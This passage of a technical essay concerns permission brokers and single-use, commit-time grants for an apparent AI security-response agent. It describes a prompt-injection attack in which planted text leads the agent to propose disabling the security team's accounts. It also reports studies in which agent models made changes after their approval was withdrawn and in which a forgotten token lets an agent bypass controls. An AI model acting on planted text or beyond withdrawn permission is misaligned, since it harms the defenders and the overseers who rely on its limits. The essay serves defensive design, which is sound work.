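| The responder's justification or severity rating | Yes, by planting text that the model reads |
| An open ticket about the incident | Yes, if the responder opens tickets itself |
| A severe detection on some machine | Yes, by running a known attack tool on his own |
| Malware found on a defender's laptop | Probably, by sending a file |
| Failed logins to a defender's account | Yes, by entering wrong passwords |
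| A successful login to that account from an unfamiliar device | Only if he can log in as the defender |
| The number of accounts disabled in the past hour | He can raise it but not lower it |
| Membership of a list of protected accounts | Only with the right to edit the list |
| An analyst's declaration that an incident is under way | Only by deceiving the analyst or taking over their account |

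A successful login from an unfamiliar device is better evidence for disabling an account than failed logins are. An attacker who logs in has taken over the account, so disabling it is the right response and cuts off their access.

The broker also has to get each fact from a source the attacker doesn't control. Software on a compromised machine may send false records, so the broker should take login records from the identity platform.

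The broker can count disabled accounts itself, so the count is reliable and the responder cannot lower it by argument. However, an attacker could use up an hourly allowance by getting the responder to disable unimportant accounts.

### A stricter policy for the running example

Suppose that the broker disables an account without consulting anyone only if all of the following are true:

- A detection system that the responder can't write to has named the account.
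- The identity platform has recorded a successful login to the account from an unfamiliar device in the past day.
- The broker has disabled fewer than three accounts in the past hour.
- The account isn't on the protected list, which includes the security team.

It sends every other proposal to a person. The table shows what would happen in four cases.

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Planted text accuses the 30 defenders | No detection names them, so all 30 proposals go to a person |
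| The attacker also enters wrong passwords for all 30 accounts | Detections now name them, but there are no suspicious logins and the accounts are protected, so a person still decides |
| An intruder logs in to five clerks' accounts from his own computer and triggers detections | The broker disables three accounts and a person decides on the other two |
| An intruder uses a clerk's existing session on the clerk's own laptop | There is no login from an unfamiliar device, so containment waits for a person |

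In the first two cases, the attack succeeds only if an approver overlooks that all 30 proposals concern the security team.

The policy can delay a justified response, as in the last case, where the intruder is real but the broker withholds permission because one kind of evidence is missing. Noyan's system left 23 per cent of tasks without a permission they needed. If a broker wrongly delayed the same share of 20 justified elevations a day, four or five would have to wait for a person. That rate comes from invented office tasks, so the rate for a responder could be very different. An organisation could estimate its own rate by running the policy on past incidents before enforcing it.

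A looser policy would delay fewer justified actions, but it would have to rely on facts that are easier to fake. The organisation might accept weaker evidence for isolating an ordinary laptop, since that is easy to reverse, and require stronger evidence for disabling an administrator's account.

### What a broker costs

The broker holds the power that the responder gives up. It can disable accounts at any hour, so an attacker who controlled it could skip the policy and disable every account in the company. But it should be easier to protect than the responder. It can be a small program that accepts proposals only in a fixed format and never reads the free text of an alert, so planted instructions have little effect on it. It loses some of this advantage if it uses a language model to judge proposals. He and Yu allow their admission layer to include several components that judge what a proposal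 means, without assuming that each one is sound.

How the broker elevates the responder also affects what an attacker could gain by compromising the broker. A broker that assigns an Entra role for each approved action needs the dangerous right to assign roles. If the broker makes the call itself, it needs only permission to disable accounts, so a successful attack does less damage, but its developers have to write code for every action it supports. Either way, the broker's root credential needs at least as much protection as the responder's did.

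A broker provides little protection if the responder can go around it. He and Yu's security argument assumes that the target platforms reject changes from anyone except the broker, apart from emergency accounts that agents can't use. They describe moving to this arrangement as complex, because an organisation has to close every other route by which an agent could make a change. In Okta's demonstration, the agent's machine could reach the production servers only through the gateway. One forgotten token with the right permission, like the one the PocketOS agent found, would let an agent bypass these controls.

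The broker also has to keep running during an incident, when an attacker may be trying to disrupt it. It is a single point of failure, according to He and Yu, who run three copies. If their broker can't reach the service that announces revocations, it refuses every request after five seconds. This prevents misuse of withdrawn permissions, but an attacker who could cut that connection would stop the responder from containing the attack. Staff therefore need a separate way to disable accounts and isolate machines in an emergency.

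Someone has to maintain the policy too. Surapani and colleagues note that no widely adopted way exists to describe an agent's task and its limits, so a policy written for one platform may need rewriting for another. Even a short policy can block legitimate work. When Noyan applied three rules to the departments' role limits without the classifier, they blocked 20 of the security department's 90 tasks. Nineteen of those tasks needed web requests but not database access, and a rule had removed web requests because the department's role allowed both.

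Mistakes can also expose the people the policy is meant to protect. Suppose an analyst joins the security team and logs in from a new laptop before anyone adds their account to the protected list. The identity platform records a successful login from an unfamiliar device. An attacker then only has to enter enough wrong passwords to trigger a detection and plant text that makes the responder propose disabling the account. The broker will disable it without asking anyone.

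## Permission for one exact action

Even a broker with a strict policy must choose which permission to grant after it approves a proposal. Suppose it approves disabling a clerk's account and gives the responder, for five minutes, a role that can disable any account in the directory. At one call a second, the responder could disable the clerk's account and 299 others before the role expires.

A single-use grant is permission for one specified action, and carrying out the action uses it up. It can have an expiry time too, but that only limits how late the responder can act. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) defines "reusable authority" as the ability to cause more than one operation. By that definition, even a ten-second token gives reusable authority. In the paper's design, the agent holds no reusable authority. It proposes an operation, an authoriser approves exactly that operation,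 and a separate custodian uses the secret and returns only the result.

### What a grant has to name

Anything the grant leaves open, the agent can choose, and so can an attacker who has manipulated it. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) ties each permit to a target, a purpose, a recipient, a required state and a period of validity, among other things. In the running example, a grant could look like this:

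| Part of the grant | Value |
|---|---|
| Operation | Disable a user account |
| Target | The clerk's account, by its permanent identifier |
| Content | Set the account to disabled and change nothing else |
| Conditions | The detection is still open, and nobody has changed the account since the approval |
| Expiry | 60 seconds after issue |
| Serial number | A unique value that the service accepts once |

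Under European payment law, the code a customer enters to approve an online payment works only for the amount and payee shown. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies the same idea to agents. Its gateway converts each proposed call to a standard form and shows the approver a description generated from that form. The approver's phone signs a hash of the call, and the gateway carries out only the call it has stored. When 15 language models acted as approvers, they caught 98 per cent of attacks with this description and 30 per cent with the agent's own. They also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled attacks.

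An exact grant can still name the wrong target. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives the example of an approved payment to "merchant 9", which another component translates into a bank account number. If that component returns the attacker's account, a permit issued afterwards will match the attacker's payment. The paper's remedy is to require a trusted directory to confirm the translation. A responder has the same problem if it proposes to disable "the user of laptop 12" and another component looks up the account, so the approver needs to see the account that the lookup returned.

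### Approvals that didn't cover what ran

Software makers have had to fix many faults in how their agents match approvals to actions. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for repaired faults in the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the open-source assistant OpenClaw.

In 12 of them, the approval never covered the action that ran, even though nothing changed between approval and execution. Cursor, for instance, showed the user a command without all of its arguments, then ran it with the hidden ones included. Claude Code users could approve a plugin at one fixed version and get the newest code from a branch with the same name as that version.

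In the other five, something changed after the approval. In one, an OpenClaw user could approve running a script, and the approval stayed valid after the script's contents were rewritten. In another, OpenClaw queued an action and still carried it out after the owner tightened the policy.

Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro chose cases that fitted the topic, so they don't show how common such faults are. But the larger group, of 12 cases, matters for the design of a grant. Checking quickly or again wouldn't have helped in those cases, because the approval was too vague to compare with the action.

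### The conditions, applied to one ticket

Santos-Grueiro proposes a rule called commit-time authorization. A service may make a change only if at least one complete and current justification covers that exact change at the commit point, the last moment when the service can still refuse. The example is a request to change the status of ticket 42 in a support system. The ticket is at version 7, a number that goes up with every edit, and the owner has given approval 3.

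| Clause | What must be true for ticket 42 | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Approval 3 is live and permits this status change | The owner withdraws the approval |
| Premise | The ticket is still at version 7, as it was when the owner approved | Somebody edits the ticket |
| Dependency | The approval process has finished | A step in it is still pending |
| Binding | The request has the approved target, operation and content | The request names ticket 99 |
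| Eligibility | No condition in this example | In other systems, somebody cancels the branch of work that sent the request |

Many services already check something like the premise, by refusing an update if the record has changed since the caller read it. But if the owner withdraws approval 3 without changing the ticket, the ticket is still at version 7, so the check passes and the service makes the change without permission.

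Under the rule, the service can still make a change after the owner withdraws one approval, as long as a second approval covers the same change in full.

### Why two approvals can't be combined

Checking each clause separately isn't enough. Suppose somebody edits ticket 42, making it version 8. The owner gives approval 4 for the new version, then withdraws that approval but never approval 3.

A service that looks for any live approval, and then for any statement that version 8 is the right version, will find approval 3 and the statement that came with approval 4. Both are genuine and current, but the owner approved the change at version 7 and changed their mind about it at version 8, and no live approval covers the ticket as it now stands.

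Commit-time authorization prevents this by requiring every fact to be labeled with the justification it belongs to, so the service can't combine the valid parts of approvals 3 and 4. Approval 3 fails because its version is out of date, and approval 4 fails because the owner withdrew it.

The same thing could happen to the clerk's account. One analyst approves disabling it after a suspicious login. The clerk resets the password, which changes the account's record. A second analyst also approves disabling the account, then phones the clerk and withdraws that approval. If the first approval is still on file, a clause-by-clause check could allow the account to be disabled even though the most recent reviewer withdrew approval. Santos-Grueiro found this kind of mixing only in constructed cases, not in the advisories, so it may be rare.

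### Checking and changing in one step

Even a complete check can go out of date before the service makes the change. In Santos-Grueiro's design, a component called CommitGate provisionally picks one complete justification. The service that stores the data then checks again and makes the change in one indivisible operation, so no withdrawal can come between the check and the change.

In a test of 300 requests to a ticket service, with approvals held in a separate service, checking only the ticket's version let through every change whose approval had been withdrawn. Rereading the approval just before the write stopped changes whose approval the owner had already withdrawn, but only the full design also stopped those whose approval was withdrawn after the reread.

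With Entra, the broker would probably have to keep the grant and make the call itself. The broker's check and Entra's change would then happen in separate systems, with a short delay between them.

### Agents that lost their permission

Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents notice that an approval is no longer valid by giving five models 18 tasks that involved lasting changes on test services. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The agent got either no signal, a notice, or a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how often each model completed the task by making a change that was no longer permitted.

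| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests as possible cyberattacks.

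The first column makes the agents look more careless than they were. In 22 of the 36 cases, an agent without a signal could not have discovered the change from anything it could read. In the other 14, ordinary reading tools would have shown the change, but the models still went ahead in more than half of them (8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 13 for Gemma).

A timely notice nearly solved the problem for three of the five models. A status tool helped much less, because most models seldom used it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet did so in 12.

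None of the tasks involved security response, and nobody was trying to mislead the agents. Text that manipulates a responder might also tell it to ignore such notices. The study is therefore stronger evidence that honest agents need a check at the service than that a notice would restrain a manipulated agent.

When the service did apply the full rule, no unauthorised change went through, but this was guaranteed because the researchers used the same rule for scoring. The agents' behaviour after a refusal is more informative. In 42 runs, a permitted way to finish remained, such as renewing an out-of-date fact. GPT-5.6 Sol found it in 30 of them, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. In a separate coding study, three models lost permission to publish to a live site, but their instructions explained that they could still publish to a test site. They published to the test site in 11 of 12 runs and stopped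 in the other. Without the approval check, they published to the live site in all 12 runs, with code that passed its tests.

The check adds almost no delay. CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the decision compared with a simpler authorisation program on the same services. Getting a grant and making the change took 47 to 57 milliseconds in all.

### Facts that the policy leaves out

A commit-time check enforces only the facts in its policy. In *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, Shu (2026) tested how much each kind of fact contributes, using 10,302 proposed actions and generated changes that made 4,403 of them invalid before they ran. Tying the permission only to the exact action let through 60.5 per cent of the invalid actions, and tying it only to the state of the authority behind it let through 39 per cent. Tying it to both, along with the policy and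 approval in force, stopped all the invalid actions and refused none of the 5,899 valid ones. The percentages depend on the mix of changes that Shu generated, but the results show that a grant needs to be tied to both the action and the conditions.

Shu's method did worse on a test suite that Zheng and Yang had written for their own system. It let through 25 per cent of the attacks, while Shu's reconstruction of CommitGate let through 44.5 per cent and Zheng and Yang's system let through none. Santos-Grueiro replies that the reconstruction used a different policy and a different service, and that the suite tests facts which commit-time authorization wasn't required to check. This is fair, but an organisation that wrote an incomplete policy would be exposed in the same way as the reconstruction.

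Tying an approval to more facts can also cause needless refusals. In one test, the policy tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so an edit to a field the agent hadn't read caused a refusal. If the clerk's grant depended on the whole account record, a new phone number could stop the containment.

### Reservations between two services

An approval service and an identity platform often belong to different owners, and neither can lock the other's records while it works. Santos-Grueiro handles this with a reservation, a single-use grant that the approval service issues for one exact change. The reservation includes the approval it came from, the version of the record, an expiry time and a serial number. The receiving service checks the reservation and uses it up in the same step as the change.

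Once issued, a reservation no longer depends on the original approval. In the test, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock, with expiry at tick 12, and the owner withdrew the approval at tick 11. The receiving service still accepted the reservation at tick 12, but refused it at tick 13 or if anyone presented it a second time. If a reservation lasts ten seconds and an analyst withdraws the approval after one second, the responder can still disable the clerk's account up to nine seconds later. The two services' clocks may also disagree slightly, which can lengthen this period by up to twice the error of either clock.

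A short expiry keeps this gap small, but some reservations then expire unused. When 16 workers changed separate records at once on cloud machines, about 96 per cent of the changes finished within a limit of 100 milliseconds, and nearly all within 300. A commercial platform reached over the internet would probably need a longer limit.

Zheng and Yang's system closes the gap differently, by having the receiving service check again for withdrawal when it uses the permit. The service therefore needs up-to-date revocation records. In Santos-Grueiro's comparison, the system refused a permit whose approval was no longer in effect, but it accepted one issued for version 7 of a ticket that had moved to version 8. In *AID-Guard* (2026), a withdrawal stops an action only if the system records the withdrawal before the attempt.

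### Retries that use an approval twice

A single-use token doesn't guarantee that the action it authorizes happens only once. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person who approves a $500 transfer. The issuer creates a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the confirmation never reaches the agent, so the agent asks again. An issuer that records only which tokens it has received will create a new one, and another $500 will leave the account.

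Agents often repeat a request when they can't tell what happened to the first one. Xu and colleagues ran three families of models through 10,152 tasks with uncertain outcomes, and the agents repeated an equivalent request in 39.8 per cent of them. The share was 58 per cent when the confirmation was lost and 24 per cent after a restart or a handover to another agent. Grants like those of Yu and colleagues didn't prevent the repeats, because the agent could get a new grant from the same approval.

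The remedy is to keep a lasting record of the approval instead of the token:

1. The issuer creates one record for each combination of an action and a person's confirmation. A repeated request gets the same record back.
2. Before the call, the system marks the record as prepared. Only one request can do this, even if several arrive together.
3. The call carries an idempotency key, a value that stays the same on every retry. A service that has seen the key returns its earlier answer and does nothing more.
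4. The system marks the record as complete when the service confirms.

This took 0.92 milliseconds on average. Xu and colleagues ran 12,000 tests in which they killed and restarted programs at awkward moments, and no action happened twice as long as the receiving service honoured the key. If the service doesn't honour the key, the record still limits how many attempts begin, but an action that failed halfway may take effect twice.

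The system also has to recognise when two differently worded requests are for the same action, such as when one identifies the clerk by email address and the other by account number. Rules written for each tool cut the share of equivalent requests it failed to match from 13.9 per cent to 0.9 per cent.

Disabling an account a second time changes nothing unless someone has re-enabled it in between. Suppose the responder disables the clerk's account but the confirmation is lost. While the responder waits for it, an analyst finds that the case was a false alarm and re-enables the account. A retry with a fresh grant would lock the clerk out again. The lasting record prevents that, and so does a condition that nobody has changed the account since the approval.

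### Thirty accounts under single-use grants

If the responder in the running example can act only through such grants, a thief who copies the clerk's unused grant can use it only to disable an account the organisation had already decided to disable.

The attacker who plants text also can't use the clerk's grant against a defender, because the target wouldn't match. His text can make the responder propose disabling all 30 security accounts, but the responder needs a separate grant to disable each one. The attacker would therefore have to get 30 approvals from whoever issues the grants.

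An attacker who deceives the approver gets valid grants. An approver who wrongly believes that the 30 accounts are compromised will approve real, current and exact permissions to disable them, and those permissions will satisfy every clause of commit-time authorization. Kodathala and colleagues say their design cannot prevent this, since a person can knowingly approve a harmful action that the screen describes truthfully.

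An exact grant limits the damage from one mistaken approval to a single account, whereas a role granted for an hour exposes every account. People in the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues approved 43.3 per cent of malicious requests when they saw the exact call. At that rate, 13 of the 30 defenders would lose their accounts if the approver judged each request separately. In practice, most approvers would probably become suspicious after seeing a few colleagues' names. But the attacker may need only one approval, because if a single analyst is on duty at night, losing that analyst's account leaves nobody watching.

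A grant also says nothing about the grants before it, so the issuer still needs the hourly limit and the list of protected accounts.

### Isolating 50 machines at once

Single-use grants are most awkward when the responder correctly decides to take many actions. Suppose an intruder's software is spreading and the responder needs to isolate 50 machines. Issuing and using 50 grants one after another, at 57 milliseconds each, would take under three seconds. At one call a second, the responder would need 50 seconds even without the grants, so they add no meaningful delay.

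People cause most of the delay. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the exact call took a median of 23.4 seconds to decide. At that pace, fifty decisions would take 19.5 minutes, about two-thirds of the average time a criminal intruder needs to reach another machine.

An approver can save time by approving a list of 50 machines at once. The issuer then creates 50 grants, one for each machine, so the responder still can't touch a 51st. Kodathala and colleagues allow something similar, a grant that leaves one detail open within a stated limit, for a fixed number of uses and a fixed time. But an approver reading a list gives each name much less attention, and an attacker could get the laptops of three analysts onto a list with 47 infected machines. Sorting the list by the owner's team would make those laptops easier to spot.

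The organisation could also let a standing rule issue the grants. Santos-Grueiro accepts a rule such as "always allow" if the issuer derives a separate grant from it for each exact action. This is fast enough for any outbreak, but if the rule covers every machine, the responder can get as many grants as it requests. Its access is then close to standing access, although a thief still can't reuse a grant, and each grant leaves a precise record.

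If all 50 grants are conditional on the version of one shared quarantine list, the first isolation changes the list and invalidates the other 49. In Santos-Grueiro's test of this problem, 16 workers tried to update one record, and only one succeeded each time, however long the grants lasted. In another test, all five models sent two changes together even though the first made the second's approval out of date. Tying each grant to the state of its own machine avoids the conflict, provided the endpoint platform keeps a separate record for each machine.
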